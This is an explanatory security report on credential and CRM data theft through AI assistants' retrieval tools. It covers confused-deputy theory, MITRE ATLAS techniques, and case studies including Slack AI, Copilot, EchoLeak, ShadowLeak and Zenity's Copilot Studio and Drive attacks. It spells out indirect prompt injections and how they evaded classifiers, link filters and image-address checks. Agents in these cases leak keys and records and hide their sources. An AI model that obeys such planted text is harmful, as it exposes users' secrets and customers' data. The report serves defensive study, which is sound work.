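# Credential and CRM data theft through AI assistants' retrieval tools

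## How an assistant reaches company data, and whose authority it uses

AI assistants in the workplace answer questions from company files, mail and customer databases as well as from what their language models learned in training. An assistant reaches each outside service through a connector (usually called a plugin in 2023), which combines retrieval tools, the functions the model can call to fetch data, with a stored authorization to use the service. One of the most valuable systems a connector can reach is the customer relationship management system, or CRM, the database where a company keeps its customers, leads, deals and support cases. Anyone who can steer the assistant, or who steals the connector's authorization, can use the connector to take customer records. They may also get credentials, meaning anything that proves a right of access, such as a password, a token or an API key (a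 secret string that identifies one program to another).

Many connectors follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets a small program called a server offer its tools to any compatible assistant. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, counted 177,436 public MCP tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. The mechanisms described below are therefore now common in offices, and most of them work the same way whichever company sells the assistant.

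### One request, step by step

Suppose a support employee asks an assistant why a customer's last two cases are still open. The application gives the model the question, some standing instructions and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the parameters it accepts. The model cannot open the CRM itself, so it outputs a structured request, which *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes as the name of an operation plus a set of parameters. In this example, the request might be a case search with the customer's name and the status "open". The model composes this query at run time from its context, which is all the text it has as input at that moment.

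An execution layer, which is ordinary software outside the model, then passes the call to the connector, which attaches a credential. Often this is an OAuth token, which lets an application act on an account without its password. The token's scopes define what the application may do, such as read cases but not delete them. The model never needs to see the token. The CRM checks that the token is genuine and unexpired and that its scopes cover a case search. It also checks which records the token's account may read, then returns the matching cases. The execution layer adds them to the model's context, and the model either answers the employee or proposes another call.

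Every check in that sequence concerns the credential. Which account the credential belongs to depends on how the company set up the connector. If the employee signed in personally, the token is tied to the employee's account, and the CRM applies the employee's permissions. If the connector uses a service account, which belongs to the software, the permissions stay the same whoever is using the assistant, and the CRM receives the employee's identity only if someone has built a way to pass it along.

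The personal token is the safer arrangement, but it identifies only the account, not whose words produced the call. The employee's question, a sentence in a customer's case and a line in a shared document can all shape the call's parameters, and the request that reaches the CRM looks the same each time.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) works through a constructed example of how far this can go:

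1. A user authorizes an orchestrator, an agent that divides a job among other agents, to summarize the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message from an outsider, and the message asks for something else, such as forwarding data or making a payment.
3. The orchestrator passes that request to a finance agent and fails to pass on the read-only limit.
4. The finance agent's tool receives a valid credential and carries out the request.

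The service at the end of the chain authenticated its caller correctly, but it had no way to detect that text in an email had caused the orchestrator to exceed what the user allowed.

### Live calls, indexes, and the secrets in both

The case search above is a live tool call. The query runs in the source system, against current records, with the credential's permissions. The other common method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software copies documents ahead of time, splits them into passages and builds an index, typically by converting each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, the software finds the closest passages and adds them to the model's context before the model answers.

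For access control the difference is considerable. A live call leaves the decision with the source system. An index is a copy, and the original permissions apply to it only if whoever built the index copied them too and keeps them current. A password that someone has deleted from the original page can survive in the index until the next refresh. (Products blur the line, since a model may well search a RAG index by means of a tool call.)

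Both methods can pick up passwords and other credentials unintentionally, because people write them down where colleagues will find them. A customer with a broken integration pastes the failing API key into a support ticket, an engineer sends a database password over chat, or a team keeps its shared login on a notes page. MITRE ATLAS (2026), a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, similarly explains that internal documents contain credentials and that a RAG database can take in those documents by accident. Its list of likely places for live tools to find credentials includes document stores such as SharePoint and Google Drive, code repositories, email, Slack and personal note-taking applications.

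Configuration files differ slightly because the secrets in them belong to the agent. An agent needs keys, tokens and connection strings to query a database or call an outside service. According to MITRE ATLAS, developers often leave these in poorly protected files for convenience, although dedicated vaults exist. An assistant that can search the folder or repository that holds such a file can return its own keys or another agent's.

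Support cases are CRM records, so a single query can return both customer data and the credentials customers pasted into their cases. Search by meaning also removes any protection that came from records being hard to find, because someone who doesn't know which of ten thousand tickets to open can now ask in plain words.

### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a lightly altered true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system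 allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

No component had malfunctioned. Hardy traced the loss to the compiler having authority from both its own licence and its user, with no way to specify which to use for a given write. Blocking the billing file by name would not have helped much, since other sensitive files were in the same directory. His remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and authorizes the program to use it. The user would then have given the compiler a capability for an output file, and could have given it one for the billing file only if they already held it.

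An assistant with a service account stands roughly where the compiler stood. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) writes the condition out. Let $\mathbf{R}$ be the set of permitted pairs, each pairing a party with a resource it may access. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a target for which

$$(s_{\text{user}}, s_{\text{target}}) \notin \mathbf{R} \quad \text{but} \quad (s_{\text{agent}}, s_{\text{target}}) \in \mathbf{R}.$$

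In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee is not allowed to read the personnel database, but the agent is, and it runs the query.

That definition assumes that the command comes from the authenticated user, but commands can also come from retrieved text. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that a model will later read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on their own test applications. It works because the user's question and the retrieved record reach the model as one stream of text. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give retrieved text less weight, which lowers the attack's success rate, but the marks are themselves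 text that the model has to interpret.

If the employee may read every record that the planted instruction asks for, the formal condition above is false. A CRM that applies the employee's permissions perfectly will still release the records. The party without authority is whoever planted the text, and the formula does not include them. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) calls this situation, in which the agent is authorized but the use is not intended, a confused deputy. The literature therefore uses one term for two failures that need different remedies. Checking the user's own permissions stops the salary request but not the planted instruction.

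Hardy's remedy does not carry over cleanly either. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) argues that the usual defences, whether they pass the program an unforgeable designator or teach it to check whose authority it is using, require a deputy that can reliably distinguish instructions from data. According to the paper, a language model cannot do this because its input does not separate the two. Testing can bound the failure rate but cannot show that failure is impossible. After 300 trials without a failure, for instance, the failure rate could still be nearly 1% (at 95% confidence), and an attacker can look for inputs unlike any in the test. The paper concludes that a security argument should not rely at all on the model behaving correctly. This is a strong position, but model training is still useful because a lower success rate makes attackers work harder, although an attacker in this setting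 may need to succeed only once.

### Three routes to the data

In the simplest theft, a person with access to the assistant asks it for passwords or customer lists, without planting any text. The person may be an employee, a contractor or an intruder in an employee's account. Sometimes the request succeeds because the connector can read what the person cannot, as in the salary example. Connectors often have wider access than the people using them. In other cases, the assistant finds a document that the person could already open because a colleague had shared it with the whole company, possibly years earlier. No permission check has failed in these cases; the mistake was sharing the document so widely.

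An outsider with no account can plant text for the assistant to read. Greshake and colleagues distinguished passive delivery, in which the attacker leaves text where a search is likely to retrieve it, from active delivery, in which the attacker sends it, for example by emailing someone whose assistant processes the inbox. MITRE ATLAS lists email, shared documents and ticketing systems as places where text can be planted in a company. According to ATLAS, the text can stay there for a long time and affect several users. A company can't block strangers from writing to its support desk without shutting down the service.

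A person at the keyboard can read the assistant's answer, but an attacker who has only planted text cannot, because the answer appears on the employee's screen. The attacker therefore also needs exfiltration, a way to get the retrieved data out. Tools that can write provide one, and MITRE ATLAS lists sending email, editing documents and updating CRM records among the variants. Stein found that MCP tools that act on external systems, rather than only reading or analysing, rose from 27% to 65% of use over sixteen months. Stein measured use by package downloads, mostly of software-development tools, and could not observe whether anyone then called the tools, so the figure is weak evidence about CRMs in particular. Stealing data through an assistant that can only read is harder but still possible, because displaying an answer can itself cause the user's software to contact an outside server.

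An attacker who steals the connector's token can bypass the model. Many tokens are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them, so *Delegation Without Trust* treats their theft and replay as a separate threat from the manipulation of an authorized agent. The thief queries the CRM directly, limited by the token's scopes and the account's permissions. Because the thief sends no prompt, the model's training, refusals and prompt filters offer no protection. The *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) from Sophos, a security vendor, cites the Salesloft Drift incident, in which a chatbot's OAuth tokens opened customers' Salesforce systems. An intruder can also combine the two routes by getting a key from an assistant and later using it to open a database directly.

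### MITRE ATLAS's names for the techniques

Three entries in MITRE ATLAS cover the retrieval side of these thefts.

| Technique | Identifier | What the attacker does | Entry created | Maturity, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data from AI Services | AML.T0085 | Collects sensitive data through an organization's AI services, from RAG databases or agent tools | 30 September 2025 | Demonstrated |
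| RAG Credential Harvesting | AML.T0082 | Uses access to a model to collect credentials from documents in a RAG database | 30 September 2025 | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | AML.T0098 | Uses access to an agent to collect credentials through its tools | 25 November 2025 | Demonstrated |

The entries classify attacks by where the data comes from, not by who started them. RAG Credential Harvesting covers both an employee who asks the assistant for passwords and an outsider who plants text instructing it to retrieve them. Planting the text has its own entry, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093), as does using stolen tokens, Application Access Token (AML.T0091.000).

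MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists Data from AI Services and RAG Credential Harvesting among the new techniques of September 2025. The entry for harvesting through tools was published in the first update of 2026, according to Zenity (2026), which sells security for AI agents and contributed to that update. Zenity had also worked with MITRE on the September additions, fourteen techniques and sub-techniques that drew on its own matrix of agent attacks. The definitions are clear enough to use regardless of who wrote them, but a listing in ATLAS doesn't show how common an attack is.

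The maturity label, introduced in the September 2025 release, comes closer to evidence. It has three grades. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research setting. "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a red-team exercise (an attack staged by testers) or in a demonstration on a realistic system. "Realized" means that a threat actor has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter the catalogue by this label and that MITRE has moved to monthly releases, so the grades may change quickly.

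As of July 2026, MITRE rated all three retrieval techniques "Demonstrated" on that scale, meaning that testers had shown them but MITRE had recorded no criminal use. Exfiltration through an agent's tools was already rated "Realized". A technique rated "Demonstrated" may already have been used in real attacks. The entry for stolen application tokens, for example, still had that rating almost a year after the Salesloft Drift thefts.

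## 2023 and 2024: plugins and assistants that search company files

Researchers demonstrated this kind of theft well before MITRE catalogued it. Greshake and colleagues released their paper on indirect prompt injection in February 2023, before ChatGPT had plugins, so they built a test assistant to stand in for the products they expected. It could search the web, fetch a page, read and send email, look up contacts and save notes. The researchers prepared everything the tools returned and used no real mailboxes.

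In one test, an incoming email led the assistant to read the address book and forward the message to other people, much as a computer worm spreads. In another, planted text told Microsoft's Bing Chat to learn the user's real name and pass it on through a link. The chatbot made small talk about the user's job until the name came up, though the researchers had not scripted how it should persuade the user.

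Bing Chat followed forbidden instructions when they came from a page, although it normally ended the session when a user typed them. The tests also showed that an assistant can leak data without any tool for sending messages, because a search query or page request may reach the attacker's server.

Greshake and colleagues listed credentials among the data that attackers might extract this way, but they took none from a company system. They reported individual successes rather than success rates, so the paper showed that the attack was possible but not how reliably it worked. The problem has persisted with later models. *HackedGPT*, by researchers at the security vendor Tenable, described flaws, present with GPT-5, that could let an attacker extract private information from a user's saved memories and chat history.

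### Plugins that set off other plugins

OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT in March 2023. The security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace the Red, soon noticed that text fetched by one plugin could start another. He had asked ChatGPT to read a web page, and a line on the page caused it to search for flights through Expedia's plugin, which he had not asked it to do.

A stray flight search does little harm, so Rehberger looked for a plugin with more access. He found one from Zapier, a service that links applications. Once a user had approved it through OAuth, the plugin could read the user's email, Google Drive and Slack. Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes his attack. A browsing plugin called WebPilot loaded a hostile page, and the text on it led ChatGPT to fetch the user's latest email through Zapier. ChatGPT then sent a summary of the email to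 the attacker's server by requesting another page. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* (May 2023), the programmer Simon Willison called it the first working attack he had seen that took private data through ChatGPT plugins.

Rehberger named the technique Cross Plugin Request Forgery, after an older attack in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send requests with the visitor's authority. ChatGPT was the confused deputy, since both plugins had worked as designed. WebPilot had read a page, and Zapier had fetched mail from an account whose owner had authorized access. Neither plugin could detect that a stranger's text, returned by the first call, had triggered the second.

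Zapier responded quickly by requiring the user to confirm such actions while signed in. The sign-in mattered because a page that controlled ChatGPT could also have told it to open a confirmation link in the chat. But Zapier could protect only its own plugin, and Rehberger wanted a general rule that no plugin could call another by default. He went on to show the need for one in Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, where he used a web page to steer a plugin for the code-hosting service GitHub. The plugin could then expose a user's private code and make private repositories public.

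He had also found a way to extract data without a second plugin. To display an image, a chat window requests it from the image's address, and a manipulated model can put retrieved data into that address. According to Embrace the Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*, he reported this to OpenAI on 9 April 2023 and OpenAI marked it "won't fix". Microsoft and Anthropic fixed it in their chatbots, according to the abstract of his December 2023 talk, CCC's *NEW IMPORTANT INSTRUCTIONS*. By June 2024, Willison had listed the same flaw in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q, Google NotebookLM and GitHub Copilot Chat. GitHub fixed it by no longer loading images from untrusted domains.

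OpenAI eventually changed course. In July 2025 Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent-security vendor Zenity, wrote on his blog that ChatGPT now checked an image's address before displaying it. He added that the check would work until someone found a way around it. The post is on the same page as his notes on that summer's attacks, *Pwn the Enterprise* (mbgsec, 2025).

### Plugins that asked for passwords

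In Rehberger's demonstrations, a third party misused legitimate plugins. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, examined how plugin makers could harm their own users. They downloaded the descriptions and technical specifications of the 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023, reviewed them manually, then installed and tested any plugin that looked risky.

The researchers judged that 27 plugins could behave in ways that would let someone take over a user's account on another service, and that 35 could collect excessive user data. Two could give their makers control of a user's machine. ChatSSHPlug asked users for the password or private key to a server. AutoInfra1 asked them to add its key to their server's list of trusted keys, which gives the same access without the password. A third plugin, PDF Exporter, turned conversations into documents. In the researchers'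 test, it received credentials that the conversation contained, although its privacy policy stated that it collected no personal information.

These counts measure what the plugins could do. Iqbal and colleagues said the cause might be bugs or careless design, and they did not accuse any plugin maker of theft. OpenAI told them that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers answered that the platform, its users and the plugins were all at risk. At least one plugin maker told them that it had already reported its problem to OpenAI, the only company that could fix it, and that OpenAI had not done so.

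OpenAI later replaced plugins with Actions, which developers attach to custom versions of ChatGPT. Actions use a similar format and carry a risk the paper warned about, that a user who trusts the maker can still lose a credential when somebody breaks into the maker's systems. Customers of Salesloft Drift lost credentials this way in 2025.

### The promise that the assistant sees only what the user sees

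Businesses wanted the same convenience for their own files, and by 2024 they could buy assistants that searched data from across the company. Slack AI answered questions from a company's chat messages. Microsoft 365 Copilot drew on emails, chats, meetings and documents, including those in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared sites and files. Both vendors gave customers nearly the same reassurance about data security.

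Slack's engineers explained that Slack AI fetched messages using the requesting user's access control list, which records what that person may open. They said it used the same code as Slack's ordinary search and would never return a result that ordinary search would withhold. Only the person who asked could see the answer. Microsoft said that Copilot showed people only data they had permission to view, and that its index for searching by meaning had the same limit.

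The reassurance is strongest when one assumes that the model is completely untrustworthy. Ordinary code checks the permissions before the model receives any text, so no wording, however cunning, can make the assistant fetch a document that the user may not open. Let $V(u)$ be everything that user $u$ may view, $R$ the material the assistant retrieves for a question, and $A$ the set of people who see the answer. The vendors promised that

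$$R \subseteq V(u) \quad \text{and} \quad A = \{u\}.$$

If both statements hold, people learn only what they could already have looked up. This guarantee is better than any promise about how a model will behave, because engineers can inspect and test the code that enforces $R \subseteq V(u)$.

The promise assumes that $V(u)$ matches what the company means $u$ to see, and that the answer does not carry data beyond the user's screen. It also places no limit on who wrote the material in $R$, so a message the user is allowed to read may come from someone who wants to steal from them.

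### Asking for the forgotten password file

Bargury tested Copilot from the position of an intruder who already controls an employee's account. In August 2024, he released a tool called LOLCopilot at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. According to Zenity's *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*, the tool could query Copilot automatically and find the account holder's closest colleagues, documents and emails about passwords. The same source lists a demonstration in which Copilot opened sensitive content despite Microsoft's data-protection controls, without leaving a trace. *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* (Schwartz, 2024) also reported Bargury's claim that attackers could take data without producing logs.

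A company that sells protection against these attacks staged them, and most of what LOLCopilot gathered belonged to the hijacked account, so the intruder mainly gained speed. Testers in client companies used a similar assistant through accounts that could also open other people's secrets.

The testers worked for Pen Test Partners, a firm that companies hire to break into their systems. Barradell-Johns (2025), in *Exploiting Copilot AI for SharePoint*, wrote that they regularly found spreadsheets of passwords and private keys in SharePoint, often with permissions that let ordinary staff read them. Finding them used to take patience. Keyword searches work badly for an intruder who doesn't know internal project names, and repeated searches for passwords may trigger an alert. Opening a file also adds the hijacked account to its list of viewers, where a colleague might notice.

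SharePoint agents removed much of that difficulty. Companies with Copilot licences got a default agent on each SharePoint site that could answer questions about the site's files, and many did not realise they had these agents. The testers could ask an agent for secrets in plain words and have it explain internal jargon. The agent sometimes refused requests that looked malicious, but it was more helpful when the testers posed as staff doing security work. In a laboratory test, a file opened directly was shown as recently viewed, but a file read through the agent was not.

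That finding concerns the history ordinary users can see. Microsoft also offered administrators tools that record who uses an agent and which files it uses to answer. Barradell-Johns mentioned these tools and said that even security-conscious companies monitored little about their agents besides cost.

The strangest example involved a text file that appeared to contain passwords, stored next to an encrypted spreadsheet. The testers' account had "Restricted View" permission, which is meant to let users read a file in the browser but not download it. Here, SharePoint also blocked every way of opening the file in the browser. The agent still printed the file's contents, and the passwords unlocked the spreadsheet.

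Microsoft kept its promise in the literal sense, because the account had permission to view the file. But the assistant showed the user the contents of a file they could not open themselves. It also bypassed the ban on downloading, since anyone can copy text out of a chat. Barradell-Johns had not yet worked out why SharePoint behaved as it did, so the case may reflect an unusual configuration.

Press headlines about "restricted passwords" followed and annoyed some administrators. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Penetration Test Asks Questions About Copilot Access to SharePoint Online* (2025) pointed to controls that would have limited the agent: correct permissions on the documents, data-loss rules written for Copilot, and a setting called Restricted Content Discovery that limits Copilot's access to confidential sites. In a follow-up, Office 365 for IT Pros objected that the test assumed a successful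 break-in, poor management and a failure to use the available tools. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* blamed the oversharing on permissions rather than Copilot.

This is largely right about who made the mistake, since the files were overshared before companies adopted the assistant, but it is less convincing as an estimate of risk. An employee looking for passwords does not need to break in, and the testers routinely found poorly managed SharePoint permissions. None of these writers measured how many companies meet the three conditions. Loose permissions had also done less harm while the files were hard to find, and Petri's own advice reflects this. Petri recommends hiding the obviously dangerous areas from Copilot first, because nobody can repair the permissions of a large, old system by hand.

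A later version of Microsoft's documentation still says that Copilot accesses only data that the user has permission to access. Microsoft now also gives administrators a list of tasks, including finding sites with overshared content, cleaning up unused sites and making sure that every site has an owner.

### An API key in a private Slack channel

Good permissions would have kept the testers from seeing that password file. In August 2024 PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI security risks, reported a theft from Slack AI in which the permissions were already as strict as they could be.

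PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* starts with a developer who saves an API key in a private channel that has no other members. The attacker has an account in the same company workspace but cannot open that channel. However, the attacker can create a public channel with no other members and post instructions for the model there. Slack lets every member search all public channels, including those they have never joined.

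Later the developer asks Slack AI for the key. The search runs with the developer's permissions, so it finds both the private message and the attacker's public one and puts them in the model's context. The model follows the attacker's instructions and, instead of answering, shows a link that looks like a routine request to sign in again. The link's address contains the key, so clicking it records the key in the attacker's server log. The attacker does not need to know in advance that the key exists.

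The victim was unlikely to trace the answer to the attacker's message. Slack AI was supposed to cite every message it used in an answer, but it cited only the developer's own, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. In a second test, where the planted text produced a phishing link with no stolen data, the citation did lead to the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were erratic.

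PromptArmor reported the problem to Slack on 14 August. Slack asked questions over the next two days, and on 19 August it judged the evidence insufficient. It wrote that members could search public channels they had not joined and that "This is intended behavior." Slack was correct about permissions, since the developer was entitled to read both the public message and the private one containing the key. But Slack had checked only those permissions, and the theft worked by using the public message to get the key out of the private channel.

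PromptArmor published its report on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. The next day Slack (2024) wrote that "under very limited and specific circumstances" someone with an existing account in the workspace could phish other users for certain data. Slack had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data. Its description of the circumstances is fair, because the attack needed an insider's account, a question on the right subject and a click. PromptArmor thought that attackers might soon not need the account, because Slack AI had begun to read uploaded files on 14 August and an employee could upload an outsider's document without knowing what was hidden in it. PromptArmor had done its testing before that date, so this remained a prediction.

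Bargury's demonstrations that same month suggest that it was a reasonable one. An attacker could target Copilot from outside the company by sending an email. In one recorded attack, Copilot searched for sensitive data, analysed it and leaked it through Bing search results. Bargury told Schwartz that he had found ten separate security mechanisms inside Copilot and that Microsoft was "working really hard". A year later he reported in *Pwn the Enterprise* that the 2024 attacks still worked. As evidence, he demonstrated a new attack in which a single outside email, which the user never touched, turned Copilot's summary of the inbox into a phishing lure.

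Slack still says on its current security page that its AI features work only with data that members can access. It now also describes several layers of guardrails against misuse, a risk that its original promise did not cover.

### What the user's permissions can limit

Running each search with the user's own permissions blocks the salary request from the previous section and limits what planted text can extract. The message in the public Slack channel could extract only what the person asking could read, so the attacker had to wait for someone who had access to a useful secret and asked about it. Agents that run on their own accounts don't have this limit, and a search index enforces it only if its copy of the permissions is accurate and up to date.

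Tightening permissions keeps an intruder who has an ordinary employee's account from reaching the password file. It could not have protected the developer in Slack, who needed access to the key. Preventing that theft means keeping hostile text out of the model's context or closing the routes by which an answer can send data out, such as links, images and web requests. Neither measure stops a person who asks the assistant for the passwords and reads them off the screen.

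User permissions also enforce least privilege only loosely. They cover everything a person needs for a whole job, and often access they accumulated over years and forgot about, while a single question seldom needs more than a few documents. When the developer asked for one key, the search could draw on every private message in the account.

Barradell-Johns's main advice was to keep passwords and keys out of SharePoint. The same habit would have protected the developer's key in Slack, since a search cannot return a key that nobody has pasted into a message. Customer records are harder to protect this way because a company keeps them in its CRM so that people can look them up.

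## 2025: agents are made to return CRM records and keys

In the attack on Slack AI, the thief had to wait for the right employee to ask the right question. By 2025, companies were also building agents that an event such as an incoming email could start, without anyone asking a question. Researchers at Zenity tested how much data a stranger could take from such an agent when it was connected to a CRM.

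### An agent that anyone could email

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets people build agents without programming. The builder writes instructions in plain English and attaches files for the agent to search and tools for it to call. In late October 2024, Microsoft published a video about a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built this way. The agent watched a mailbox for customers' requests, looked up each customer's earlier work with the firm, chose a suitable consultant and emailed that person the request with some background.

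In *A Copilot Studio Story*, Sharbat (2025) describes how he and his colleagues at Zenity built a simplified replica to attack. An email from any sender could start the replica. It could search a file listing the employee responsible for each customer account, fetch records from Salesforce with one tool and send email with another. For each request, it was supposed to identify the responsible employee, add details from Salesforce and forward everything to that person.

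The researchers took the position of an outsider who had found the mailbox's address. They sent four emails containing planted instructions:

1. The first led the agent to reply with the names of its knowledge sources, the files it could search.
2. The second produced a list of its tools with their descriptions, including the tool that reads Salesforce records.
3. The third asked for the customer-account file by name, and the agent mailed back its contents.
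4. The fourth told the agent how to use the Salesforce tool, and the agent fetched customer records and mailed them to the attacker.

Nobody at the company had to read, click or approve anything. Intruders normally lose time because they don't know which files and tools exist or what they are called, but the first two emails got the agent to supply this information.

*AgentFlayer*, a series of posts from the vendor research group Zenity Labs, reports that the agent sent all of the roughly ten rows in the replica's file. Zenity Labs claims that an agent can leak about 100 rows in one pass, but a ten-row file cannot demonstrate that. The email from the fourth step carried dozens of CRM records, as many as would fit. Zenity Labs describes this as extracting the entire CRM, but it presents evidence of only one email's worth of records, although an attacker could presumably send further requests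 for the rest.

This is a confused deputy in the strict sense, because the sender had no right to read any Salesforce records but the agent's stored connection could read them. In Slack AI, the search stayed within the permissions of the developer who asked, but here no employee was asking, so the only limit was the access the builders had given the connection.

Zenity both built the replica and attacked it, which limits what the test can prove. It never attacked McKinsey's own agent, which drew on several databases rather than on Zenity's Salesforce account. Zenity says that McKinsey's agent also accepted email from anyone, but its evidence is a promotional video, which is a weak guide to how a firm has set its permissions. The replica does show that a builder could assemble such an agent in Copilot Studio and that the platform's protections did not stop the theft.

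Zenity reported the attack to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April, and Zenity found the next day that its attack no longer worked. On 28 April, Microsoft rated the flaw critical and paid a bounty of $8,000. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports, which it describes as often overhyped, but treats this one as serious because Microsoft's security team did.

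Microsoft did not explain the fix. Zenity Labs concluded from its own tests that the fix was mainly a classifier that recognizes injected instructions and keeps them from the agent. If so, a differently worded email might still get through, and the agent would have the same access as before. Zenity Labs advises builders to specify which addresses may trigger an agent. That works for an internal mailbox, but a customer-service mailbox has to accept mail from unknown senders.

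### EchoLeak and the employee's own permissions

Microsoft 365 Copilot was a harder target because it did not start work when an email arrived and could not send email by itself. An outsider needed an employee to ask it something, and then another way to get the data out. Aim Labs, the research group of the security vendor Aim Security, found a way to steal data without the employee clicking anything. It named the attack EchoLeak. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711.

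*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that begins with an email to an employee, who does not need to open it. When the employee later asks Copilot about an ordinary matter, Copilot's search retrieves the email along with legitimate material. Text planted in the email leads Copilot to choose the most sensitive item in its context and write it into the address of an image, which the employee's browser loads automatically. Rehberger had reported the same image technique to OpenAI in 2023.

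Copilot first had to find the email in a search. Aim Labs made the email long and divided it into parts that each seemed to be about a common office topic, so that it could match questions on many topics. Aim Labs did not know how Copilot's index worked, but in its tests Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

Microsoft had put four safeguards in the way:

- A classifier looked for injected instructions in incoming text. It missed this email, which read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI.
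- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognize every way of writing one.
- The browser loaded images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request.
- Copilot normally cited its sources. The email asked its recipient not to refer to it, and Copilot left it out.

An early version of the attack required the employee to click a link, and another required them to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar SharePoint site. The Teams service made both steps unnecessary, but even a "zero-click" attack requires the victim to use Copilot. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), explicitly assumes that the victim does so at least occasionally.

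This attack differed from the one on the Copilot Studio replica mainly in whose access was used to fetch the data. Copilot searched with the employee's access, so the first part of Microsoft's promise, $R \subseteq V(u)$, held. The second part failed because the contents of the answer reached someone other than the employee, so $A$ was no longer $\{u\}$. The attacker could obtain anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and whatever the search had just retrieved, but nothing from a colleague's private files.

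Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data elsewhere in its context. This is another confused deputy problem, but the new name suggests that a defender could check whether an outsider's message refers to information beyond itself. Aim Security sold a product that it said did this.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. A public account of the flaw followed on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

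Whether EchoLeak was the first attack of its kind, as Ravia claims, depends on how narrowly one defines that kind. In August 2024, Bargury had already shown Copilot leaking data after an outside email, and Zenity (2025) describes that work as zero-click too. Zenity and Aim Labs both have an interest in having been first. Aim Labs published an unusually complete account of how each safeguard failed.

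A related attack, ShadowLeak, worked without the user's browser. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that gathers material for long reports and could read a user's Gmail. Hidden text in an email led the agent to collect inbox data and visit a web address containing that data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that this request came from the agent's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might see nothing. OpenAI fixed the problem in early August 2025, after a report in June, and there was no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

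### API keys in Google Drive and on a developer's machine

Two of the attacks that Zenity presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2025 went after API keys.

The first attack used a ChatGPT connector to Google Drive. In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* post, a user uploads a document from an untrusted source and asks for a summary. Text in the document, too small and pale for a person to notice, leads ChatGPT to search the user's Drive for API keys and put any it finds into the address of an image. The connector was authorized to access the Drive, even though the user had asked about only one file.

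OpenAI's check on image addresses stopped the first attempt. Bargury had said the check would last until someone found a way around it, and his colleagues then found one. ChatGPT would display images from Microsoft's Azure cloud storage, where any customer can host a picture and log requests for it. The address passed the check because the host was reputable, even though an attacker controlled the picture and could read the log.

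In another version, the attacker shares the document to the victim's Drive instead of waiting for the victim to upload it. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reported that this required no action from the victim, but the victim still had to ask ChatGPT something. In the recorded demonstration, the victim asks for a summary of a meeting, according to a WIRED report quoted in Schneier's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025).

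OpenAI mitigated the specific technique, according to AllMind's *A Single Poisoned Document Could Leak ‘Secret’ Data Via ChatGPT*, a short news summary. OpenAI later published a paper on a stricter approach, which generally allows an address only if it is already in OpenAI's search index or comes from the user's own message. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes a remaining leak that OpenAI acknowledges. If a model can choose among many permitted addresses, each choice reveals a little information, though much less than an address containing a whole key.

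The second attack reached a developer through the support desk. Cursor is a code editor with an AI agent, and developers often connect it through MCP to Jira, a system for tracking tasks and bugs. Many companies automatically copy customers' support emails into Jira, so a stranger's email can become a ticket that a developer asks Cursor to handle.

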